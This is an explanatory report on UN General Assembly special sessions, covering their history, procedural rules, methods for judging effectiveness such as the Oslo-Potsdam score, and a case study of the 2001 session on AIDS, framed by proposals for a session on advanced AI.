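# Special sessions of the UN General Assembly: what past sessions achieved and what one on advanced AI could add

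## What is a special session, how is it called, and what can it decide?

A special session of the United Nations General Assembly is a meeting of all UN member states on a stated subject, outside the Assembly's yearly session. Diplomats shorten the name to UNGASS. The first, in 1947, was on the future of Palestine, and the most recent, in 2021, was on corruption. Sessions in between covered disarmament, the world economy, illegal drugs, AIDS and COVID-19, among other subjects. A session can last a single day or several weeks. Presidents or ministers usually attend, and member states usually adopt a political declaration or a plan of action, which they undertake to follow but which is not legally binding.

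Proposals for a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI) date from 2024, and advocates repeated them in 2025 and 2026. AGI means AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. How much such a session could achieve depends partly on AI and partly on the special session as an instrument, which has a record of more than seventy years.

### The 32 sessions so far

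The United Nations keeps a table of special sessions, with the document that convened each one and the vote on each text. In December 2025 the table had 32 entries and ended with the corruption session of June 2021, and no other session appears to have followed. One entry is wrong. It gives the twelfth session as a 1984 meeting on Africa's economy, when the twelfth was in fact the second disarmament session, in the summer of 1982. (The entry's own reference, to the final document of the first disarmament session, gives the mistake away.)

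| Subject | Sessions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial disputes, decolonisation and apartheid | Palestine (1947, 1948), Tunisia (1961), Namibia (1967, 1978, 1986), apartheid (1989) | 7 |
| Paying for peacekeeping | General (1963), the UN force in Lebanon (1978) | 2 |
| World economy and development | 1974, 1975, 1980, 1986 (Africa), 1990 | 5 |
| Disarmament | 1978, 1982, 1988 | 3 |
| Drugs | 1990, 1998, 2016 | 3 |
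| Reviews of earlier UN conferences | Environment (1997), population (1999, 2014), small island states (1999), women (2000), social development (2000), cities (2001), children (2002) | 8 |
| Health | AIDS (2001), COVID-19 (2020) | 2 |
| Other | Sixty years since the liberation of the Nazi camps (2005), corruption (2021) | 2 |

Most early special sessions were called over a crisis or a dispute about money. From 1974 the world economy became a prominent topic, and in the late 1990s the Assembly began using special sessions to review major UN conferences, usually five years after the conference. These reviews explain why nine special sessions opened between June 1997 and May 2002, but only five in the next nineteen years.

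### What the Assembly can do, in any session

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, they may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to governments or the Security Council, the 15-member body with primary responsibility for peace and security. Governments are not legally bound to follow these recommendations. UNU-CPR's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024), which a research centre of the UN University wrote for the Assembly's president, explains that the Charter mentions mandatory powers only in its articles on the Security Council and the International Court of Justice. The Assembly must also refer to the Council any question that calls for "action", which the Court has read as coercion or enforcement.

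The main exception is the UN's budget, which the Assembly approves under Article 17 and divides among the members, who then owe their shares. A state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the state could not help falling behind. When the COVID-19 session opened in July 2020, Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, Somalia and Venezuela were in that position, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Begins First Special Session Since 2016 to Discuss COVID-19 Pandemic*.

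Article 22 also lets the Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks it needs. It has set up commissions of inquiry and peace operations this way, though a peace operation also needs the consent of the state where it works. In 1962, the International Court of Justice considered the legal weight of such decisions in a dispute over who had to pay for UN operations in the Middle East and the Congo. According to UNU-CPR, the Court found that the Assembly's powers are "not merely hortatory" and that some of its recommendations have "dispositive force and effect".

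A special session has all of these powers, and past ones have used most of them. The 1947 session set up the Special Committee on Palestine, by 45 votes to 7, and the 1948 session created the post of UN mediator there. In 1963 the Assembly passed seven resolutions on how to pay for peacekeeping. Four special sessions admitted new members to the UN: Burma in 1948, Kuwait in 1963, Zimbabwe in 1980 and Namibia in 1990. Special sessions now usually produce declarations out of habit and political convenience, but the Charter does not limit them to declarations.

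A special session cannot make law for governments that do not want it, but it can start the process of making a treaty. The Assembly sets up a negotiating committee or calls a conference, states negotiate a text, and the treaty binds only those that ratify it. In 2000, for example, the Assembly created a committee to negotiate the UN Convention against Corruption, and it adopted the finished text in 2003. Any binding agreement that a special session set in motion would likewise arrive years later.

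Assembly recommendations sometimes have later effects because other bodies with their own powers choose to take them up. In 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, which is separate from the UN, later created one. UNU-CPR's *Cases of Practice* (2024) also describes how the International Court of Justice took note of an Assembly resolution on the invasion in the same proceedings in which it ordered provisional measures to protect Ukraine.

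On subjects that involve security, Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. In the UN's first years, members took this to cover anything on the Council's agenda. They have since applied the rule less strictly, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted that the two bodies may handle the same matter in parallel.

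### Emergency sessions, high-level meetings and world conferences

Three other kinds of UN meeting are easy to confuse with a special session. The closest in name is the emergency special session, which dates from the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 3 November 1950. According to the resolution, as quoted in the United Nations' *Emergency Special Sessions*, one can be called only when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Security Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly can then meet within 24 hours. The procedure brings speed and political attention but gives the Assembly no extra legal powers.

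The session on Ukraine is a recent example of an emergency session. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council. The Council then voted 11 to 1, with three abstentions, to call an emergency session, a decision that needs nine votes from any members and cannot be vetoed. The Secretary-General notified members on 27 February, the Assembly met on the 28th, and on 2 March it condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Members tend to adjourn emergency sessions and resume them later rather than close them. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session*, states resumed the Ukraine session as late as February 2026. By October 2023 there had been 11 emergency sessions, six of them on the Middle East, according to Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023). Emergency sessions go straight to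 the plenary, the full meeting of all members, without committee work or a year spent preparing a plan of action.

A high-level meeting is a gathering of leaders or ministers on a single subject during the Assembly's regular session. That session opens each September and, according to the United Nations' *All sessions*, works most intensively until December. Organisers often schedule high-level meetings for the week in September when presidents and prime ministers are already in New York. The Assembly adopts the resulting declaration as an ordinary resolution, with the same legal weight as a special session's declaration. A special session, however, has its own number, agenda and credentials check, and in principle it doesn't have to compete with the rest of the Assembly's business.

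World conferences differ more from special sessions. The best-known example is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Assembly usually decides to hold a world conference, but the conference then has its own rules of procedure and often a host government, and it may run alongside the negotiation of a treaty. Special sessions have often followed up on these conferences. The 1997 session reviewed what governments had done since Rio, and seven others in the table above also followed up on a world conference.

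### Who can call one

Article 20 of the Charter provides for special sessions "as occasion may require" and obliges the Secretary-General to convene one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of the UN's members. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) set out three procedures for calling a session under this article.

The Assembly may set a date for a special session by resolution during a regular session (Rule 7). The Security Council or a majority of members may also ask the Secretary-General to call one (Rule 8). Any single state may make the same request (Rule 9), in which case the Secretary-General must immediately ask all the other members whether they agree. The session goes ahead if a majority agree within thirty days.

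The Assembly has 193 members, so a majority is 97. Under Rule 9, that many must agree to the session, so a government that doesn't reply has in effect said no. A resolution under Rule 7 can pass with far fewer votes. It needs a majority of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, and the quorum for any decision is also 97. If only 97 members attended and 40 of them abstained, 29 votes would carry the resolution. Nobody would want to launch a session with so little support, but the lower threshold makes a resolution the easier route for a sponsor with lukewarm backing. Rule 7 also sets no deadline, so the Assembly can choose a date four years away and leave itself time to prepare.

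The Assembly called about 25 of the 32 special sessions by its own resolution or decision. The Security Council called one, in 1948, on Palestine. Britain requested the first session, Algeria requested the sixth, on raw materials and development, and a group of 38 states requested the 1961 session on Tunisia. According to the UN's table, the 2005 commemorative session was called "by agreement among Member States".

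### How quickly it can happen, and how quickly it does

Under Rules 8 to 10, a special session requested by one government must open within 45 days if enough members agree. If a government writes to the Secretary-General on 1 March and the other members are notified the same day, they have until 31 March to concur. If the 97th agreement arrives on that last day, the session must open within fifteen days, by 15 April, and the Secretary-General must give at least ten days' notice, by 5 April. The notice period is the only minimum, so if 97 governments agreed on the first day, the session could open on 11 March.

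If the Security Council requests a special session, it must open within fifteen days and members must have fourteen days' notice, so the notice has to go out almost immediately.

In practice the wait has varied from under two weeks to almost four years. Rough dates in the table below for the start of the wait are based on the number of the convening resolution. For example, Resolution 67/193 belongs to the regular session that began in September 2012.

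| Session | Request or decision | Opening | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 8 August 1961 | 21 August 1961 | 13 days |
| COVID-19 | After the declaration of a pandemic in March 2020 | 10 July 2020 | At most four months |
| AIDS | By September 2000 | 25 June 2001 | Nine months or more |
| Disarmament, first | Late 1976 | 23 May 1978 | About a year and a half |
| Corruption | 17 December 2018 | 2 June 2021 | Almost two and a half years |
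| Drugs, third | Late 2012 | 19 April 2016 | More than three years |
| Disarmament, second | 30 June 1978 | 7 June 1982 | Almost four years |

The Tunisian session shows that the Assembly can act as quickly as its rules allow. But that session dealt with a military clash that had broken out three weeks before the request, and it had to produce only one resolution about one dispute. A plan of action on drugs or disarmament involves dozens of ministries in every government and takes far longer to negotiate.

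The long waits before some sessions were not all spent negotiating. In 1978 the first disarmament session decided to hold a second one as a review, and diplomats did not spend the next four years working on the text. Outside events can also delay a session. The session on children was due in September 2001 but was postponed to May 2002 after the attacks on New York.

The timing of the COVID-19 special session is hard to measure. It opened on 10 July 2020, when the Assembly could not safely fill its hall and had not yet settled how to hold formal meetings online. Leaders and ministers did not speak until December. The UN's table lists the convening document as a resolution from the regular session that began that September, two months after the special session opened. Rule 6 allows the Assembly to adjourn any session and resume it later, so it can open a session formally to meet a deadline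 and hold the main meeting afterwards. A future special session could also open early in this way, but agreeing on a text would still take as long.

### What may go on the agenda

The subject of a special session is hard to change once the request is submitted. Under Rule 17, the provisional agenda contains only the items in the request. Any member, any principal organ of the UN or the Secretary-General may propose supplementary items up to four days before the opening. Under Rule 19, adding these items, or any proposed during the session, to the agenda requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Most items in a regular session need no such majority.

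This gives the drafters of the request a good deal of power through their choice of words. A narrow title keeps out unrelated disputes that a hostile or opportunistic delegation might want to attach, but it can also exclude an issue that turns out to be central. Items are easier to remove than to add, since Rule 22 lets a simple majority amend or delete an item.

Special sessions sometimes take up more business than the rule suggests. The 1967 session, which met on South West Africa (now Namibia) and on peacekeeping, also postponed a UN conference on outer space. Zimbabwe and Namibia each joined the UN on the opening day of a session about the world economy. Hardly anyone opposed this business. On contested subjects, delegations seldom argue over the agenda and instead argue over the text, where they can dispute any sentence without needing a two-thirds majority.

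### How a text gets written

Most of the work on an outcome document happens before the session opens. The Assembly first passes one or more resolutions on what diplomats call modalities: the dates, the kind of text it wants, the body that will prepare it, and the terms on which outsiders may attend. The preparatory body may be a new committee or an existing one with some expertise. Its members go through a draft line by line and usually keep disputed wording in square brackets until they settle it.

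The corruption session followed this pattern closely. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Special session of the General Assembly against corruption*, the resolution of 17 December 2018 called for a "concise and action-oriented" political declaration. It assigned the negotiations to the conference of states that belong to the UN's anti-corruption treaty and required those states to agree on the text by consensus before the session. The Assembly set the exact dates only in August 2020.

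Issues that the preparatory body leaves unresolved go to a Committee of the Whole, which meets during the session and is open to every member state. Under Rule 65, the Assembly makes a final decision only after receiving a committee's report, unless it decides otherwise. The UN's table lists this committee as the "Ad Hoc Committee", beside most of the main texts from 1974 to 2002. Its negotiations could run past the session's scheduled end. The session on social development, for example, was due to finish on 30 June 2000 but adopted its text on 1 July. Once the committee finishes, the plenary adopts its text, normally without reopening it.

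More recent sessions have tended to drop the middle stage. The declarations on AIDS in 2001, drugs in 2016 and corruption in 2021 all went directly to the plenary. The plenary adopted the drugs text at its first meeting, on 19 April 2016, with two days of the session left. Every minister who spoke afterwards was commenting on a finished document. Agreeing the text beforehand means a president can come to New York without the risk that talks will collapse in public. But anyone who hopes to change the outcome has to take part in the preparatory body, often in another city and a year earlier, which small delegations may find difficult.

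### Consensus, votes and reservations

The Assembly decides "important questions" by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The Charter's list of these includes recommendations on international peace and security, the admission of members and the budget. Everything else passes by a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution can pass even when many governments abstain. The resolution condemning Russia in March 2022 received 141 of the 146 votes cast, while 35 members abstained.

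The General Assembly used to vote often at special sessions. The 1963 resolutions on peacekeeping costs each drew 11 or 12 votes against, and the resolution on Tunisia passed by 66 to 0 with 30 abstentions. The last recorded vote in the UN's table was on Namibia, on 20 September 1986, and every resolution since has been adopted without one.

The Assembly adopts a text without a vote, or by consensus, when the president asks whether anyone objects and no one does. This is weaker than unanimity, because governments that dislike parts of the text may still put reservations on record or dissociate themselves from particular paragraphs. Their dissent appears in the record of the meeting, not in the final document, and does not change the text's legal status.

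No state has a formal veto in the Assembly, and any delegation can ask for a recorded vote. But when the Assembly insists on consensus, as it decided to do for the corruption session before negotiations began, a single government can hold out until the others soften a passage or drop it. Supporters of consensus usually argue that governments are more likely to carry out something they have accepted than something others voted through over their objections, which matters a great deal when the text isn't binding. Critics usually object that the result is only as strong as the least willing governments will accept. Negotiators can also fail to reach consensus at all, as at the second and third disarmament sessions, which produced no resolutions except on delegates' credentials.

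During the pandemic, the Assembly extended its use of consensus with a "silence procedure". The president circulated a draft decision to all members, and it took effect if no one objected by a deadline of at least 72 hours. At the first meeting of the COVID-19 session, delegates took note of six decisions adopted this way, according to a United Nations summary. The procedure works for routine matters but is poorly suited to a contested declaration, because any one delegation can block a decision by emailing an objection.

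### Who else gets into the room

Only states can vote. Companies, scientists and campaign groups have no right under the rules to speak, although plenary meetings are normally public. The Assembly has made exceptions since the first special session in 1947, when it voted 44 to 7 to grant the Jewish Agency for Palestine a hearing and 39 to 1 to grant one to the Arab Higher Committee.

Today the modalities resolution usually sets the rules for outside organisations' access. Those that already hold consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council generally get in. Others must apply, and a single government's objection is often enough to keep them out. Those admitted may do most of their speaking in round tables and side events. At the corruption session, the chair of the campaign group Transparency International and the head of the UN's business network appeared in a side event.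 Outside groups may have more influence on the positions delegations bring to the session. The UNCAC Coalition (2021), a network of civil society groups that follows the anti-corruption treaty, held virtual briefings before the session. By its count, 38 of the 80 countries that gave national statements mentioned the importance of involving civil society.

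## How can anyone tell whether a session was effective?

Counting the countries that mentioned civil society at the corruption session shows only what their representatives said. Separate evidence is needed to show whether their governments then gave campaigners more freedom to work, and further evidence to show whether corruption fell as a result.

Researchers who study international agreements usually separate outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what an agreement produces on paper, such as declarations and regulations. Outcomes are changes in how governments and other organisations behave. Impact is change in the problem itself. For example, a declaration against corruption is an output. If a government then opens a public register of company owners, that is an outcome, and if officials steal less money as a result, that is impact.

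Most of this research is about environmental "regimes", meaning the rules and organisations that states set up to manage a shared problem such as damage to the ozone layer. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) reviews this research and warns that new rules and even new behaviour do not guarantee progress on the problem. A special session is a meeting, but it can start or change a regime, so the same questions apply.

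### Keeping a promise is not the same as having an effect

A text is effective if it changes what would otherwise have happened. Compliance doesn't show this, because a government can do everything a text requires without changing anything. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, Russia agreed to keep its greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 no higher than in 1990. By 1997 its emissions were already about a third below the 1990 level because much of Soviet industry had collapsed, so Russia met its target comfortably without having to cut anything.

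Governments write their own targets, so easy ones are common. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) points out that states do not normally accept obligations they are unable or unwilling to meet, which makes treaty targets a poor yardstick. Judging by targets can also understate success. A government that promises to halve deaths from a disease and cuts them by a third has broken its promise, but it may have achieved far more than one that promised a 5% cut already under way.

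Researchers disagree about whether even the ozone treaties changed behavior, though many regard them as the great success of environmental diplomacy. Some quantitative studies suggest that the main producers might have cut ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily. Case studies, which trace decisions step by step, conclude that the treaties changed what governments and companies did. Young suspects that professional habits explain part of the split, since political scientists tend to think well of political institutions and economists tend to doubt them.

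### A score from 0 to 1

The best-known attempt to measure effectiveness is the Oslo-Potsdam score. Arild Underdal, a political scientist in Oslo, originally made two separate comparisons: the actual result against what would have happened without an agreement, and the actual result against the best that states could have achieved together. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), combined them into one number and tried it on two treaties about air pollution that crosses borders:

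Effectiveness = (actual result − no-agreement result) ÷ (best achievable result − no-agreement result)

Suppose, for example, that without an agreement there would be 100 cases of some harm a year. With the agreement there are 60, and the best possible agreement would have reduced them to 20. The agreement prevented 40 cases out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that the agreement made no difference, and 1 would mean that no agreement could have done better.

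The score does not measure the absolute size of an agreement's effect. If the three figures were 22, 21 and 20, it would still be 0.5, though the agreement would have prevented only one case. Underdal's two separate comparisons avoid this problem, but they produce two results instead of one.

In practice, people can usually count the 60 actual cases, at least roughly, but they can only estimate the 100 that would have occurred with no agreement. The next table changes only that estimate and keeps the other two invented figures fixed, at 60 actual cases and 20 at best.

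| Cases expected with no agreement | Cases the agreement prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 140 | 80 | 0.67 |

Overestimating the expected number of cases distorts the score more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true figure was 60 rather than 100, the agreement achieved nothing, but if it was 140, the score rises only to 0.67. Below 60, the score is negative, meaning the agreement made matters worse. The score also depends on the best achievable result. With 100 cases expected, an optimum of 40 instead of 20 raises the score to 0.67, and an optimum of zero lowers it to 0.4.

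Comparing cases before and after the agreement can overstate or understate its effect, because cases may already have been rising or falling. Suppose they fell from 90 in the year before it to 60 afterwards, a drop of 30. If there would have been 100 without the agreement, it prevented 40, but if there would have been 65, it prevented only five.

Hovi and colleagues list better ways to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. Researchers can ask panels of specialists, simulate the political decisions, or work out what each country would have done if it had weighed only its own costs and damage. They can fit a statistical model and set the agreement's influence to zero. They can also start from the situation before the agreement, provided they then trace how much of the later change the agreement could plausibly have caused.

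Whatever the method, Hovi and colleagues advise changing as little history as possible in the counterfactual. For a special session, that means imagining that the session never happened but everything else did, including the UN's other meetings. The realistic alternative is often a high-level meeting in September or an ordinary resolution, and rarely no action at all, so a session deserves credit only for what it added beyond that alternative.

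Missing data is only one of Young's objections to the score. He also argues that people disagree about what the "best" result is, and that an agreement could score well on its own subject while its side effects did more harm than good. Hovi and colleagues reply that no critic has produced a better method. They add that the score can rank two agreements, or two periods, correctly even if both estimates are wrong, as long as the errors are similar. In his rejoinder, *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young granted that the approach has much to recommend it conceptually but held that its two hypothetical quantities remained a fundamental problem.

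The data on UN special sessions are too poor to calculate a credible score. The formula is still useful for checking claims of success, because anyone who claims a session succeeded should be able to say roughly what would have happened without it and how much better the outcome could have been.

### What the evidence on treaties suggests

In two research projects, specialists coded the effects of many environmental regimes so that researchers could compare them statistically. According to Young, half of the 37 cases in the first project, by Edward Miles, Underdal and others, produced changes in behaviour, and 35% did much to solve the problem. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared this project with the second, which covered 23 regimes, and concluded that regimes often make a difference but seldom on their own.

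In the second project's data, detailed and demanding rules were associated with better compliance and more improvement in the problem, while legally binding rules were associated with almost no gain in compliance and less improvement. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states grow reluctant to bind themselves as the rules become more demanding. The result is mildly encouraging for special session declarations, since a text's precision may matter more than its legal status. But both projects selected regimes founded on binding treaties, so even the non-binding rules they studied were backed by a treaty.

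The broadest review of treaties is less favourable. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) looked for every quantitative evaluation of treaties among more than two countries. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Their statistical synthesis used the 82 stronger studies, which covered 53 treaties.

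These studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A high value can mean either a large effect or a small one measured very precisely.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (2022), a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. They add that for some of these treaties, the reason may be a lack of rigorous studies rather than failure.

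Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside these two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

That advice goes further than the evidence supports. ABC 17 News reported that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did nine of the 20 on trade and finance, but none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two environmental treaties. States may also accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, in which case enforcement would reflect commitment more than cause it.

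### What this means for non-binding declarations

Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties and did not estimate the effects of declarations, but some of their findings are discouraging for special sessions. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies showed no measurable effects, and results tended to weaken as more states took part in negotiations, perhaps because consensus among many governments dilutes the text. A special session includes every UN member and cannot enforce its declaration.

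Treaties showed larger effects when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the contact and social pressure of negotiation may matter more than the legal process that follows. If so, a special session could produce some of the same benefit without a treaty. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case neither the pressure nor the law caused much of the change.

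There is less direct evidence on non-binding texts. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code of practice to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries badly need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined four high-income countries four years later. Most of the people interviewed there reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. People interviewed after eleven months had said much the same. These findings suggest that adopting a text may not lead to action, although interviews can miss slow or indirect effects, and this is one code among many.

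A declaration can also have an effect indirectly. If governments create a fund or open treaty talks after a session, most of the later benefit will come from the fund or the treaty. The session deserves a share of the credit only if it made that step more likely or made it happen sooner.

### Credit, timing and choice of subject

Establishing whether a session caused a later change is especially hard because its declaration addresses every government at once. For many treaties, researchers can compare states that joined with states that did not, but a declaration adopted by consensus leaves no comparison group. They can still check whether policy changed soon after the session, whether budgets and laws cite its text, and whether governments that promised more also did more. None of these checks rules out a common cause, such as a new technology or a scandal that prompted both the session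 and the reforms. On some subjects, including drugs, governments also disagree about which figures would count as success.

Judgments of a session's effectiveness can depend on when it is evaluated. According to Young, the European regime on air pollution gained strength slowly, while the one protecting North Pacific fur seals succeeded for a time and then declined. Someone evaluating them after two years would have underrated the air pollution regime and overrated the fur seal regime. Waiting longer allows effects to appear, but other influences also build up, which makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without the agreement.

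An evaluation of a special session should also cover the period before it meets, starting when the Assembly decides to hold it. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) notes that some researchers want evaluations of agreements to include the time before they take effect. Governments knew in December 2018 that a session on corruption was coming, so any law they passed in 2020 in order to have something to announce was a response to the session.

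The way states choose subjects for special sessions can make the sessions look more or less effective than they were. States may call a session because every other forum has failed to solve a problem, and the session then looks weak even if it did as well as anyone could. They may also call one when agreement is already close, and the session then gets credit for a deal that would have been reached anyway. The difficulty of the subject can also matter a lot. In the data from Miles, Underdal and others, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 when a capable institution handled a well-understood problem on which interests did not clash badly. They were 1 to 8 when a weak institution faced a poorly understood problem and sharply opposed interests.

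The UN's table of sessions leaves out proposals that never won enough support, which makes it hard to compare subjects that got a session with similar ones that did not. A partial solution is to compare repeated sessions on one subject, such as the three on drugs or the three on disarmament. The subject stays roughly the same across those sessions, though the politics around it changed.

### Six tests

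Since no reliable score is available, the following tests give a consistent way to compare sessions. The last test matters most, and the others are mainly signs that a session may have led to the result it checks for.

1. Did the session adopt a clear and dated commitment? The text should say who will do what, and by when, so that an outsider could tell whether it happened. A date alone is not enough. Alfvén, Erkkola and colleagues (2017), in *Global AIDS Reporting-2001 to 2015*, recall that the UN's development targets of the 1960s came without adequate plans or monitoring, and that results often fell far short.

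2. Did the states that matter most agree? These are the states whose behaviour drives the problem or whose resources could solve it, and they differ from subject to subject. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* (2024) proposes weighting a treaty's membership by its members' share of the world economy. The biodiversity convention, which the United States has not joined, then scores 0.714 out of 1. Economic size would be the wrong weight for nuclear disarmament, where the states with the weapons count most. Consensus passes this test only if none of the key states entered a reservation on the central point.

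3. Did new money follow? It must be additional to what donors had already planned, and they must have paid it, not just pledged it. The ozone regime's Multilateral Fund, for example, helped developing countries to do without ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Kalfagianni and Young.

4. Did the session create an institution or change an existing one? A secretariat, a scientific body or a stronger mandate can keep working after the delegates go home. The body needs staff and something to decide or do, and a name on an organisation chart does not qualify.

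5. Do governments report regularly on what they have done? After the 2001 AIDS session they did so on an unusual scale: 186 states, or 96% of the UN's members, took part in the 2012 round, as Alfvén and colleagues found. Reporting makes results visible, but the treaty review found no link between transparency and effectiveness, so on its own it is weak evidence of success.

6. Did the problem change measurably, in a way that can plausibly be credited to the session? This requires a baseline, the trend before the session, and a traceable path from the text to what governments did and from there to the result. It also requires an honest look at other explanations. Where the evidence supports only a share of the credit, the session should get only that share.

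## What did the 2001 session on AIDS achieve?

The special session on AIDS met in New York from 25 to 27 June 2001. According to the UN General Assembly's *2001 Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* (2001), 36.1 million people were living with HIV at the end of 2000, three-quarters of them in sub-Saharan Africa. About 22 million people had already died, and the epidemic had orphaned more than 13 million children.

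Doctors could treat HIV by 2001. From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, let patients in rich countries live with an infection that had killed almost everyone who caught it. But a year's treatment typically cost $10,000 or more, far more than most African health ministries could afford. Prices began to fall before the session. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year. Several large drug companies also announced steep price cuts for the worst-hit countries, according to a United Nations account of the session.

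### Who pressed for it

Ukraine, which had more than 38,000 registered cases and a fast-growing epidemic, proposed the session (Hyde, 2001). The ten states that sponsored the resolution setting its dates included Austria, Cuba, Ireland and Saint Kitts and Nevis (United Nations, 2000), but no major power. UN budget officials estimated that the Assembly's plans for the session could add about $1.6 million to the UN's costs.

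AIDS was already high on the political agenda before the session. In September 2000, world leaders had agreed to halt the spread of HIV and begin to reverse it by 2015. The Security Council had discussed the disease three times (United Nations, 2001). In April 2001, African leaders meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, set a target of spending 15% of their national budgets on health. So governments would probably have done more about AIDS each year even without a special session.

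The session drew 12 heads of state, 14 heads of government and more than 900 people from civil society, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights (2018).

### What governments promised and what they delivered

Most of the commitments in the Declaration have deadlines. Governments were to have plans and laws ready by 2003 and services running by 2005, and a few targets were set for 2010. The results in this table are approximate, and UN agencies have since revised some of the underlying estimates.

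| Commitment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against discrimination | 2003 | Two-thirds of countries did not legally protect the groups most vulnerable to HIV |
| Spending of $7–10 billion a year in low- and middle-income countries | 2005 | About $8 billion |
| 25% fewer people aged 15–24 living with HIV, as a share of their age group | 2005 in the worst-hit countries, 2010 worldwide | Uneven, but by 2009 the rate of new infections at all ages had fallen by more than 25% in 33 countries |
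| Share of infants infected down by 20%, then by 50% | 2005, then 2010 | About one in ten pregnant women with HIV received preventive drugs in 2005, and about half in 2010 |
| HIV education and services within reach of 90% of young people, then 95% | 2005, then 2010 | In surveys around 2010, only about a third of young people could answer basic questions about HIV correctly |

Governments met the spending target and missed most of the targets for services. Little had been achieved by the first deadlines. At a review in September 2003, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Assembly that a third of all countries had no policies to give women access to prevention and care, RFE/RL reported. More than a third of the heavily affected countries had no strategy for orphans, although the Declaration had asked for one by that year.

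Some of the targets also predated the session. The Declaration describes the 25% cut among young people as "internationally agreed", because the 1999 special session on population had already adopted it, along with the 90% and 95% targets for education. In 2001 governments added a promise to turn the 25% goal into national targets by 2003.

The Declaration set no numerical target for treatment. Governments undertook to "make every effort" to provide the best attainable standard of care "progressively", and they declared that prevention had to be the mainstay of the response. Yet the number of people taking antiretroviral drugs in low- and middle-income countries rose from about 1.3 million at the end of 2005 to about 6.6 million at the end of 2010. Treatment was the decade's biggest improvement even though it was where the Declaration had committed governments to least, which makes it harder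 to credit the Declaration's targets for the progress.

### The groups that the Declaration did not name

Delegates had not finished the text when the session opened. According to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, its president said he regretted that states still differed on certain issues. The Nation's *Fighting AIDS in the UN Cafe* (2001) reported that several Islamic countries disliked passages about the empowerment of women, among other things.

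An earlier draft named men who have sex with men, sex workers and people who inject drugs as vulnerable groups that needed protection. A small group of Islamic states, backed by the US government, insisted on removing the names, according to aidsmap's *UN Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* (2001). The final text refers instead to "identifiable groups" with high or rising rates of infection. It kept some of the measures those groups needed, including a commitment by countries to expand access to condoms and sterile injecting equipment by 2005.

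The same dispute arose over who could speak. A bloc of mainly Muslim countries tried to keep the International Gay and Lesbian Human Rights Commission out of a round table, using a procedure that Windy City Times' *UN debates gay issues for 1st time* (2001) likened to a fraternity blackball. Canada and the Nordic countries led the opposition, and the Assembly debated for almost three hours before letting the group take part.

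Removing the groups' names let the Assembly adopt the Declaration without a vote, but also made it easier for governments to neglect the people concerned. Kort (2009), in *XVII International AIDS Conference*, notes that some states again refused to name the groups in the 2006 declaration and then left them out of their progress reports. The Assembly first named them in 2011. Its *Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026) reports that these groups, together with transgender women, prisoners and the sexual partners of all of them, account for 49% of new adult infections worldwide. The share is 26% in eastern and southern Africa, where HIV spreads widely in the general population, so the omission probably did least harm in the region with the most infections.

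### The session's part in the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pools money from governments and private donors and distributes it as grants. Annan called for such a fund at the Abuja summit in April 2001. In his foreword to the United Nations' *Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* (2001), a booklet printed after the session, he wrote that contributions and pledges had passed $1 billion and that all sides agreed the fund had to be operating by the end of the year.

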